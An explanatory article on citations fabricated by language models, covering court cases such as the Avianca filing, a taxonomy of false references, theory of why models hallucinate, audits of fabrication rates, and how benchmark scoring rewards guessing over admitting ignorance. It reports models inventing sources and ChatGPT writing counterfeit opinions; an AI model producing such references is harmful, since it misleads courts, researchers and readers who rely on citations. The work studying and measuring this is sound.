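# Fabricated Citations and Counterfeit Sources Produced by Language Models

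## What a citation claims and how it can be false

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes cite court cases, research papers and web pages that do not exist. These citations follow the usual form, with plausible names, dates and page numbers, so a reader has little reason to doubt one before trying to look it up. Lawyers have put them in court filings since at least 2023, and researchers have published them in journals.

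In an early case, a passenger sued the airline Avianca in a New York federal court, and his lawyers, who had used ChatGPT for their research, cited a decision called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. They gave a volume and page number and attributed the decision to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, but nobody could find it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) identifies a real case with a similar name, an unrelated 2008 suit against a pharmaceutical company. Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, counts at least six nonexistent decisions in the lawyers' filing. When the judge and the other side challenged them, the lawyers filed what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

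A *fabricated citation* is a reference to a source that does not exist, regardless of what the person or model that produced it believed or intended. The source it presents as real, here the *Varghese* decision, is a *counterfeit source*.

### Four assertions in one line

A writer who cites a source claims, usually implicitly, that it exists, that the details given identify it, that it says what the writer attributes to it, and that the writer consulted it.

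Two of these appear almost word for word in the research literature. Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, an audit of biomedical papers published in *The Lancet*, take every reference to assert that a verifiable source exists and that it supports the claim. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, describes an invented reference that survives peer review as implicitly declaring the same two things.

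A citation also asserts that its details are correct. Together, the authors, title, journal, volume and page should identify a single work, as should the case name, volume, page and court in a legal citation. Many scholarly references also carry an *identifier*, a code that should lead to exactly one work. The most common are the DOI (digital object identifier), which publishers and preprint repositories assign, and the number that the biomedical database PubMed gives to each paper it indexes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, observe that bibliographic details are easier to check than most of what a language model writes, because a DOI either resolves to the right paper or doesn't.

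Consultation is the least visible of the four assertions. Writers do cite works at second hand, and nothing on the page shows it. If a writer copies a correct and relevant reference from a chatbot's answer without opening the source, only this assertion is false. That may do no harm in a particular case, but readers rely on somebody having looked, since that is the easiest point at which to stop a false source. Consultation doesn't guarantee that the other assertions are true, since a person can read all of Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* and still type the wrong year.

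If the source does not exist, the other three assertions fall with the first, because there is nothing to identify, to quote or to read. (The Avianca lawyers did eventually have something to read. It was a counterfeit.)

A failed search does not prove that a source does not exist, since the index may be poor. Research Information's *The fake citation landscape* recommends checking the journal's own page for the cited volume and issue, and warns about translations and journals that are hard to access. A printed volume has fixed contents, so if something else appears on the cited page, the source almost certainly does not exist. References to unindexed reports or dead web pages cannot be checked this way.

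### Language models and their errors

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) explains that developers break trillions of words into units called tokens and map each token to a position in a mathematical space, where words that tend to occur together lie close to one another ("dog" is near "puppy" and far from "dinosaur"). The trained model writes an answer by predicting one token after another. A reference is also a sequence of tokens, so a model can produce one without consulting a catalogue.

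Many current products add *retrieval*, which means the system looks up documents in a database or on the web before or while it answers. This helps, but citations can still be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three models with web search on and found that only about half of the bibliographic entries were right in every field.

*Hallucination* is the usual name for false content that a language model produces in fluent, plausible form. Such content is a hallucination whether or not anyone notices that it is false. Resnik and Hosseini instead explain hallucination as a prediction that human users do not consider correct. That can't be quite right, because it leaves out the false references that users accept, which do the most damage.

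*Confabulation* comes from the study of memory disorders, where patients fill gaps in their recollection with plausible false accounts without meaning to mislead. Several writers prefer the word for language models. It implies more than "hallucination" does about how the falsehood came about.

### Kinds of false citation

*Varghese* is about as clear an example of a wholly invented source as any on record, yet even it used real names. China Southern is a real airline, the Eleventh Circuit is a real court, and the fake opinions were attributed to real judges, whom the lawyers later had to write to.

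A fabricated scholarly citation is usually a composite of real authors and an invented title. One article in the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* credited the journalist Ivan Oransky with "A new kind of watchdog is shaking up research", supposedly published in *Nature* in 2019. Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, a site that reports on withdrawn papers, never wrote it. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference to article* reports that five of the article's 17 references did not appear to exist, three others had wrong DOIs or links, and one led to a retracted paper. Topaz and colleagues found a 2025 paper on a technique in urinary surgery in which 60% of the 30 references they checked were invented. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) quotes them describing how each invented reference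 fitted the paper's narrow topic and carried the names of real urologists. A specialist who vaguely remembers the names may be more likely to accept such a reference.

A *corrupted reference* points to a real source but gets some of the details wrong. *Utilizing artificial intelligence in academic writing* evaluated a review article on fertility preservation that ChatGPT-4 wrote. Twelve of the article's 25 references were corrupted, and four were invented. In a typical corrupted reference, the model gave the correct title of a guide to cross-border reproductive care but added false details. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports the same imbalance for a newer model on orthopaedic questions, with about 7% of references invented and 37% carrying a wrong PubMed number.

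The line between corrupted and invented references is less clear than these counts suggest. *Hallucinated citations are polluting the scientific literature. What can be done?* (Nature, 2026) reports that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who hunts for fabricated papers, found a reference to his own work that he did not recognise. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but it listed the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. This could be described as a badly corrupted reference to the preprint or a fabricated citation of a *Nature* paper that never existed. The first description seems better because a reader who searched for the title would probably find the preprint, but the choice depends on how many details can be wrong before a reference no longer identifies a document.

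Researchers differ on when a faulty reference counts as fabricated. Topaz and colleagues call a reference fabricated if its title matches no existing publication, but treat a loosely abbreviated title as an error. Naser scores each reference out of 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and year, and classes anything below 65 as hallucinated. A reference with a perfect title but the wrong authors and year scores 60, so it counts as hallucinated. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* would class the same reference as only "inaccurate", because it reserves "hallucinated" for references to publications that can't be found. Two studies could therefore report different fabrication rates for the same list of references.

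A citation can also carry a real identifier that belongs to another work. Academic Jobs, a careers site that covered the *Lancet* audit, mentions references on biomarkers in rheumatology whose identifiers led to studies of nematode worms. Research Information fully documents one case, a reference to an article on thyroid nodules in *Cancer Cytopathology* whose DOI opens a different article. Linardon, Jarman, McClure and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, checked 33 DOIs that GPT-4o had put on invented references and found that 21 belonged to unrelated papers. A working link is therefore no evidence that the cited work exists, and a reader has to compare the page it opens with the reference. References to real works can also have the wrong identifier, as with the PubMed numbers in the orthopaedic test, so a wrong identifier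 alone does not show whether the cited work is real or invented.

A citation can correctly identify a real source but attribute invented words to it, and checking that the source exists will not catch the error. UNC Law Library reproduces the discussion of one example in *D'Ambrosio v. Meta Platforms*, a 2026 decision of the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, where the cited case was real but the quotation was invented. Some filings in Charlotin's database have only this fault. The entry for *Fahey v. Wally's Las Vegas*, from January 2026, lists five false quotations and no invented cases.

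The last kind of false citation names a real source that does not support the claim. Charlotin's entry for the Avianca filing lists seven misrepresentations of case law, along with ten fabricated items and one false quotation. Resnik and Hosseini give a hypothetical example in which a writer cites Kuhn's 1962 book for the view that ethical standards are important to scientific progress. The book exists and the details are right, but Kuhn made no such claim. Writers made this kind of error long before language models existed. A 2025 meta-analysis by Baethge and Jergas, which Resnik and Hosseini cite, found inaccuracies in almost 17% of the quotations it covered in medical publications, and about half of those were major.

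| Kind of false citation | Does the source exist? | Do the details identify it? | Does it say what the writer attributes to it? | Did the writer consult it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented source | No | No | No | No |
| Real authors, invented title | No | No | No | No |
| Corrupted reference | Yes | Only partly | Often | Cannot tell |
| Real identifier of another work | Depends on the rest of the reference | No | Depends on the rest of the reference | Cannot tell, unless the work is invented |
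| Invented quotation | The source does, the passage does not | Yes | No | Not for that passage |
| Real source, unsupported claim | Yes | Yes | No | Cannot tell |

A lawyer who cites a case also implies that it is still good law, a claim the table does not cover. An overturned decision can pass all four tests and still mislead the court.

### Where the word "fabricated" stops

Courts have had to decide which of these failures they mean when they accuse someone of filing fabricated citations. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein drew an unusually precise distinction in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a spring 2026 decision of the federal court for the Southern District of New York that sanctioned attorney Tricia Lindsay. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* quotes the decision at length.

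Gorenstein left out citations with arguable typographical errors, such as a case that exists and supports the point but is not at the volume or page given, and citations that are correct except for the case name. He also left out cases on the right topic whose holding the lawyer had "completely mischaracterized", though he called such citations grossly misleading and said they might warrant sanctions on their own. He kept cases that "cannot be located at all by name" and cases that were not where Lindsay said they were and had nothing to do with the propositions she cited them for.

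A citation belongs in that second group only if it has both faults, because anyone can get a page number wrong by mistake. If the case also concerns something else entirely, a mistake is a poor explanation, and the shared name looks like coincidence. Rao and Callison-Burch found a comparable pattern in model output, where some entries had a single wrong field while in others the author, title and venue were all wrong.

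The definition omits a real, correctly located case that has no bearing on the proposition. It is neither a mischaracterised case on the same topic nor one missing from its stated place, and it involves no invented quotation.

Charlotin's database is wider, covering decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. It held 1,455 decisions by 17 May 2026 and, according to the vendor Vaquill, 2,184 by 10 October. It sorts the material under four labels: Fabricated, False Quotes, Misrepresented and Outdated Advice. A second label records the type of material affected, such as case law, a legal norm or an exhibit. Gorenstein's "fabricated" corresponds roughly to the first of the four labels alone. Under his definition, the seven misrepresentations in the Avianca filing would probably not count, and neither would the false quotation. The database's total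 overstates the number of filings with invented cases, since entries such as *Fahey* contain none.

UNC Law Library describes another scheme, which the legal research service Lexis is preparing. It has separate categories for fictional citations, fictional case names attached to real but unrelated citations, fictional quotations, and fictional holdings. Gorenstein would treat the first two alike.

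### Fabricated and confabulated

In ordinary English, "fabricate" suggests a culprit, and US research misconduct policy uses the word for making up data and reporting them. But one can establish that a citation is fabricated without knowing anything about a culprit, by searching for the source and finding that it doesn't exist.

Gorenstein defined the fabricated citations by what he could and could not locate, then separately asked where they had come from. He saw two plausible explanations: a person had deliberately made them up, or an AI system had. Lindsay said that no other person had played a substantive role in the drafting. She later suggested that AI features in Lexis might have generated the citations, but she gave no specifics. Gorenstein concluded that she had used an AI program and failed to check its output. He inferred this by elimination, and the citations would still have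 been fabricated if the inference were wrong.

Topaz and colleagues list three possible origins for a fabricated reference in a published paper: paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts), deliberate misconduct, and careless use of AI writing tools. Resnik and Hosseini suspect that people rarely invent citations unaided, and they know of no reported instance. They may be right that this is rare, but readers can't tell from a reference list alone which explanation applies to a given entry.

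Researchers use the terms for false citations loosely. *Confabulated references in the age of AI* uses "confabulated" in its title and "fabricated" in its text for the same references. Resnik and Hosseini define a "hallucinated" citation solely by the absence of the cited work, and allow that a human could produce one. Both papers apply these terms based on the output, although the terms suggest a cause.

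It is clearer to use "fabricated" for the output and "confabulated" for its origin. Calling *Varghese* fabricated means that no such decision exists. Calling it confabulated also means that a model produced it to fill a gap and that nothing in the process aimed to mislead. When Linardon and colleagues prompt GPT-4o and record an invented paper, they know that the model produced it, but they cannot tell from the citation's text whether the model was filling a gap with no aim to mislead, because that depends on what happened inside the model.

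## How a language model produces a source that does not exist

### Fixed form, arbitrary content

A language model writes a false reference the same way it writes a true one, one token at a time. The two differ in how much of the reference the model could have learned.

A language model easily learns the form of a reference (surnames, initials, year, title, journal, volume and pages) because its training text contains an enormous number of examples. Some of the content follows patterns too. A paper on heart valves probably appeared in a cardiology journal, and if a journal publishes one volume a year, the volume number follows from the date. But author names and page numbers can't be worked out from a paper's topic. A model can only reproduce them if they were in its training data, and for many papers they appeared there rarely or not at all. In those cases, the model still produces names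 and numbers in the right form.

In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model listed a 2010 paper by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". No such paper exists, but parts of the reference are real. The journal it names exists, and Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan did co-write a paper on product preferences, though the model gave both of them the wrong initial. The first four words of the title match those of a real paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee, "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis".

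Each step is plausible given the text before it. "Raghunathan" is a likely name after "Chitturi" because the two appear together elsewhere. After "RFM and CLV: Using", "customer data" is an ordinary phrase, whereas "iso-value curves" is a rare one that the model would need to have memorised. Niimi infers that the model merged several genuine records. This is inferred from the output, since nobody traced the computation, but the names and the start of the title are unlikely to match real papers by chance.

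### Why a well-trained model makes errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, argues that such errors would arise even if every sentence in the training data were true. It proves that a model that is bad at telling valid text from invalid text must often generate invalid text.

Take all plausible strings of text and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. For citations, V would contain references to real works, and E would contain well-formed references to works that do not exist. Now build a test in which half the items come from the (valid) training distribution and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. If the model gives a string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, the classifier labels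 it valid, and otherwise it labels it an error. Kalai and colleagues show that

generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is tiny for references, because far more papers could plausibly exist than do. δ measures miscalibration, here the difference between the shares of the model's output and of the training distribution that lie above the threshold. It should be small after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. If it were large, scaling the probabilities of the outputs above the threshold up or down would improve the predictions.

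The bound comes from counting the classifier's two kinds of mistake. Suppose it accepts a tenth of the errors. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of the model's output. Suppose instead that it rejects a tenth of the valid strings. If the model is well calibrated, about a tenth of its output also lies below the threshold. There are too few valid strings to account for that tenth at such low probabilities, so errors make up nearly all of it. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake can occur on only half of the test.

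A model with no record of either an obscure paper or an invented one on the same narrow topic can't tell which is real without looking them up. Its misclassification rate is then near one half, and the bound implies that nearly everything it generates on such topics is wrong, unless it declines to answer.

Kalai and colleagues dispute the common view that language models hallucinate because they predict one word at a time. Their proof uses only the probabilities of whole strings. The RFM paper describes how an invented reference takes shape word by word, but a model that produced the whole reference at once would face the same problem.

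"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucination is not inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. But it predicts text poorly, and pretraining optimizes for predicting text.

### Facts that appear only once

The argument also implies that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts, those that follow no pattern, should be at least about the fraction of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which opens with the example of references to nonexistent article titles.

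A statistical estimate by Alan Turing helps explain why language models invent sources. If a naturalist records 1,000 birds and 200 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to an unrecorded species is roughly 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how much the data leaves out, and a calibrated model fills that gap with plausible inventions.

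The full theorem subtracts some corrections from this rate. The largest is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. It is about 12 percentage points at a million examples but half a point at a billion, so for large models the bound is close to the simple rule. A calibrated model can also do about as well as the bound allows, so the rule isn't just a pessimistic estimate.

The theorem only partly fits references. It assumes that every answer is random and independent of the others, but a paper's topic helps predict its journal. It applies better to co-authors or page numbers than to the reference as a whole. Nobody outside the companies that make commercial models can count how often a given record appears in the training data, so the theorem doesn't predict a fabrication rate for citations.

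### Much-cited papers come out better

Researchers have used a paper's citation count to estimate how often it appears in the training data. A paper with thousands of citations appears in thousands of reference lists, many of which will be in that data. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computer science topics and checked all 100 references in Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some wrong details, and 17 matched nothing.

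References above the median of 818 citations averaged about 1.25 on a scale from 0 (invented) to 2 (correct), while those below it averaged 0.73. This comparison is partly circular because it appears to include all 100 references, and invented papers have no citations, so they would automatically fall into the lower group. Niimi avoided this problem in another analysis by excluding the invented papers. Among 81 references to real papers, the similarity between the generated details and the true ones rose steadily with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. The model reproduced the records of papers with more than roughly 1,000 citations almost word for word.

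*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025), an extended version of the study, uses the same 100 references to examine which details the model learns first. The model got titles and first authors right for papers with relatively few citations, but it got venues and numbers right only for papers with many more. This would explain why corrupted references so often have the right title and first author. Even with highly cited papers, the model sometimes mixed up two that had similar titles and overlapping authors.

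That evidence covers only one model and one field, but other tests had similar results. Naser reports that in Linardon and colleagues' test of GPT-4o, 6% of the citations on major depressive disorder were fabricated, compared with 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Naser also reports that Mugaanyi and colleagues found rates above 80% for prompts about lower-income countries. In Naser's own audit of ten models, every model fabricated more when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" references than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. The direction of that result is more reliable than its size, because Naser gives overall rates of 74.1% and 55.0% for the two kinds of prompt, but no model in the paper's own table exceeds 56.8%.

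A model may be most likely to fabricate when it has learned a little about a topic. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test in which fragments of niche knowledge were enough to trigger a wrong answer, while models sometimes admitted ignorance about completely unknown topics. The RFM paper seems to be an example, since enough real fragments were available to assemble a reference.

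### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to make it answer questions helpfully and hallucinate less. This training could teach the model *abstention*, which means declining to give an answer it cannot support. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstention. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it.

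They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and charging t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and zero for "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when c is greater than t, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only above the stated threshold. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper's text gives the penalty as 2, which must be a slip, because its formula gives 3.) Suppose a model has a 20% chance of producing the right reference. If it answers, its expected score is 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, so it does better to abstain and score zero. Under plain scoring, abstaining also scores zero, but the same guess has an expected score of 0.2, so the model does better to guess.

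Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its marking guide suggests that "I don't know" might score lower than a passable answer containing a hallucination. On nearly all of these tests, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits it doesn't know. They conclude that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

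The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it does not show how much of the problem comes from benchmarks. Developers also train models on human ratings, and people may prefer an answer to a refusal. To settle this, someone would have to change the scoring, retrain a model and see whether it fabricates less, because a survey of benchmarks is not enough.

### A test of 26 models without web search

After auditing published papers, Topaz's group tested the models directly in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026). They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked 26 models from eight developers to supply the missing reference in full, including authors and an identifier. The models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, ranged from leading commercial systems to small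 open ones, and none had web search.

The researchers searched for every title in four bibliographic indexes and checked possible matches by hand. They kept the audit's title-based test for fabrication, and called a reference verifiable if its title matched a real paper and at least one identifier led to that paper. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a fabricated reference and 30.9% a verifiable one. In another 12.0%, the paper was real but no identifier led to it, and in 1.7% the model declined to answer.

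These totals depend on which models the researchers chose, because fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral that produced no verifiable references. Among the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. When a developer had models of several sizes in the study, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references, which is expected if recall depends on how much a model can store. For example, 2.2% of references from Meta's Llama 4 Scout were verifiable, compared with 36.5% from the larger Llama 4 Maverick.

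The test was harder than many everyday requests. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was one the group had previously identified as fabricated. Some of those passages may make claims that no real paper supports, in which case the only good response is to decline. The titles the models produced bore little resemblance to those of the fabricated references already in print, and the identifiers almost never matched. This counts against the idea that models mainly copy false references from their training data.

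Even when a model named a real paper, it often got the authors wrong. Among verifiable references, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Usually the model got the first author right and invented the co-authors. This is roughly what the account of arbitrary facts predicts, since a paper's topic gives some indication of its journal but none of its fourth author. The result for years is harder to reconcile with Niimi's extended paper, which concludes that GPT-4.1 had barely learned publication years. The difference may be partly because Topaz's figure covers only references with a working identifier, which are probably the ones the models remembered best.

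Models that were about equally good at finding a real paper could differ greatly in how well they described it:

| Model | Verifiable references, as a share of all responses | Author list right, as a share of verifiable references |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |

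No model got every field right in more than 54.6% of its responses, a figure that Claude Opus 4.6 reached.

Claude Opus 4.8 had a low fabrication rate largely because it often declined to answer. It declined 52.1% of the prompts, saying it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, gave fabricated references in 13.0% of all its responses. Opus 4.8 therefore gave users fewer false references than Sonnet 4.5, but the references it supplied were more likely to be fabricated. The only other model that declined fairly often was Claude Haiku 4.5, in 14.9% of its responses. These figures don't show whether a model that declines can tell what it has memorised.

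### A retest with the opposite result

In November 2026 *Nature* reported on an analysis that seems to contradict these figures. According to UA.News' summary, *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, the analysts took 50 widely cited behaviours of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025 and gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had mostly disappeared in newer models, on average about 16 months after publication. The newest models never or almost never invented academic sources. The analysts published their results in a blog post, without peer review.

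The retest found that three unwanted tendencies had grown stronger, including models' preference for their own writing over that of people and other models. This makes it less likely that the analysts' method simply favours new models, though it is weak evidence about the result for references.

The difference in models can't easily account for the gap between the two studies. The models' release dates overlap by almost two years, and Topaz's 2026 models still fabricated over a third of the time. Leaving out the small models doesn't remove the problem either, because the study's models that rarely declined all had fabrication rates of at least 13.0%. Only the retest could have included models released after May 2026, which might be much better. But newer models don't always fabricate less. In Naser's audit, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated 56.8% of its citations, compared with 48.8%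 for its predecessor, Haiku 3.5.

The prompts are a more likely explanation. Early studies of fabricated references typically asked for several papers on a broad topic. A model can answer such a request with famous papers, which it reproduces well. Topaz's passages each called for a particular kind of source, often on a narrow point, with every detail filled in. Naser's audit used the more open kind of request, and GPT-5-mini fabricated only 11.4% of its references. The real papers it cited had a median of 1,036 citations, compared with 362 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that fabricated most. GPT-5-mini also gave about half as many references. It may have done well partly by citing fewer and better-known papers.

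The kind of detail in a prompt matters. *What do LLMs know about journal articles* cites work by Johnson and colleagues in which more specific prompts seemed to give more accurate references. Naser describes the opposite for GPT-3.5 in economics, where references became less reliable as prompts became more specialised. Added details should help if they identify a known paper, but should make references less accurate if they narrow the topic to a few obscure papers. Topaz's passages often narrowed the topic in this way.

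Another drawback of reusing published prompts is that developers can read the papers too. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, said in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that AI companies spend their time producing models that respond to observed problems. If developers have trained against the well-known examples, the original prompts will make the models look better than a fresh test would.

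Web search could close most of the gap by itself, because Topaz's models worked from memory and a model that can look up titles should invent far fewer. Refusals could also matter, because an analyst who counts only invented sources will treat a refusal as a success. UA.News does not report how the retest handled refusals or whether the models could search. Refusals alone are unlikely to explain the result unless they have become much more common, since only two of Topaz's 26 models refused more than 3% of the time.

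The most plausible reading is that both results are correct for different requests. New models probably rarely invent a source when they can search or choose a famous paper, but they still often fabricate one when asked to recall a particular obscure paper from memory. Giving both sets of prompts to the same models, with search on and off, would test this. Topaz, whom UA.News also quotes, points out that fabricated references in published papers have increased since 2023, and that not all the writers are using the newest models.

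### What retrieval repairs and what it leaves

Retrieval adds search results to the text the model continues from, so the model can copy author names and page numbers instead of recalling them. This helps most with facts that were rare in training. The effect on short factual questions is large. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 Thinking with web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a benchmark of such questions whose own errors limit the maximum score to about 97%.

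References are a harder case. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers. The models filled in 83.6% of the individual fields correctly, but only about half of the entries were fully correct, because an entry has up to nine fields and all of them must be right. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones.

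Rao and Callison-Burch take this drop as evidence that the models rely on memory even when they can search. That is probably part of the cause, but the newest papers are also harder to find. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026, although its training data ended before either group appeared. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this difference to search engines not having indexed the newest papers yet.

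They also tested a remedy called clibib, a program that fetches official records from bibliographic databases without using a language model. In the better of two arrangements, the model searched and wrote its entry, then revised it against the fetched record. This raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%, though more than a fifth still contained a mistake. The revision made a correct field wrong in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 4.8% when the model searched, fetched and wrote in a single stage.

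Kalai and colleagues note that their scoring argument applies equally to models with retrieval, because a benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

Retrieval also does not ensure that a real source supports the claim it is cited for. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* describes a test in which GPT-5.4 answered questions about documents. It scored 87.1 for the quality of its answers but only 59 once it also had to cite the right place. The documents existed, so the model could fail by citing the wrong document or the wrong page.

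Commercial legal research tools show the same weakness. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve real legal documents before answering. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) reports that these tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of responses. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support its claim. These are therefore not rates of invented cases, since a response could correctly cite a real decision and still be counted.

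## Citations as an information channel and how far fabrication has damaged it

Most readers look up very few of the references they see. A doctor might read a review article with 150 references and open two. The other 148 still affect what she believes, because she assumes that a claim with a reference is more likely to have evidence behind it than one without. In this sense, citations are an *information channel*, a way for people to learn about something they cannot see directly, which here is whether a source exists and what it says.

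### Why an unchecked citation is informative

The doctor's assumption used to be safe. To invent a convincing reference, a writer had to know who worked on the topic, which journal would have published the paper and what its volume numbers looked like. Anyone who looked up the reference could expose the writer. It was usually easier to cite a real paper. Maxim Topaz, the Columbia University nursing researcher who led the *Lancet* audit, told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that AI has made inventing references effortless and that peer review was not designed to catch fake ones.

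The *likelihood ratio* expresses how much a citation should affect a reader's confidence. It is the chance of seeing the citation if a supporting source exists, divided by the chance of seeing it if none does. Multiplying the reader's earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

odds after seeing the citation = odds before × P(citation | supporting source exists) / P(citation | no supporting source exists)

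Here is an example with invented numbers. A reader starts out thinking a claim has a 50% chance of having a supporting source. Writers add a citation to 90% of claims that have such a source and to 1% of claims that don't. A citation is therefore 90 times as likely to appear on a supported claim as on an unsupported one, and seeing one raises the reader's confidence that the claim has a source to 98.9%. If chatbots make inventing references so easy that 30% of unsupported claims carry a citation too, the ratio falls to 3 and the reader's confidence to 75%, although honest writers behave as before and their references look the same.

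Slight increases in the chance of an invented citation matter because that chance starts out so small. If it rose from 1% to 2%, the ratio would halve to 45. The reader's confidence would drop by about one percentage point, to 97.8%, but their chance of being wrong would nearly double.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how far it shifts the probabilities of the possible states of the world. His measure takes the logarithm of each state's new probability divided by its old one, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. With base-2 logarithms the result is in bits, and a signal that completely settles a question with even odds carries one bit. In the example, the citation carries about 0.91 bits when the ratio is 90 and 0.19 bits when it is 3. This drop in the ratio reduces the reader's confidence by a quarter and the citation's information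 by about four-fifths.

### The comparison with deepfakes

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, applies Skyrms's account to video in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). Deepfakes are realistic videos, made with machine learning, that typically show people saying or doing things they never said or did. As deepfakes become common, viewers are more likely to see convincing footage of events that did not happen. Fallis concludes that videos in general, including genuine ones, then carry less information. This matters because, as Fallis points out in *Seeing is not believing*, people have limited time and energy, so they need some sources they can trust without much checking.

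The same reasoning applies to citations, except that anyone can check a citation by searching for its title, while most viewers of a video have no way to go back to the event it shows. Editors could restore much of the lost information by checking every reference against a database before publication. Checking does sometimes fail. Topaz told 林 that he became interested in the problem after using a chatbot to polish a commentary he had written. He knew that such tools hallucinate and checked all the references, but the journal's editor still questioned one, which the chatbot had made up.

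People also trusted video and citations for different reasons. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) attributes trust in video partly to how hard it was to fake, and describes older footage as constrained by the physics of light. Citations never had a physical link to their sources, so readers relied on the writer's effort, scholarly norms and the risk of exposure. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, argues that deepfakes look much less alarming once we recognise how much trust in recordings also depends on social norms. If so, the question for citations is whether those norms still work when producing a citation no longer takes effort.

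*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022), Atencia-Linares and Artiga's reply to Fallis, describes how animal signals stay reliable despite fakes. Sometimes the sender and receiver want the same thing, as when a hungry chick begs from its parent. Sometimes the animal's body makes faking difficult. A funnel-web spider signals its weight by vibrating a web, and a light spider can't easily seem heavy. Faking can also be a greater burden than honest signalling, and other animals may punish cheats. Language models have removed most of the difficulty and burden of inventing a reference. But researchers still want a literature they can rely on, and an author whose references turn out to be fake can still lose a paper or a reputation. Punishment works less directly on someone who pastes in a chatbot's references believing they are real, because it helps only if it makes that person check them.

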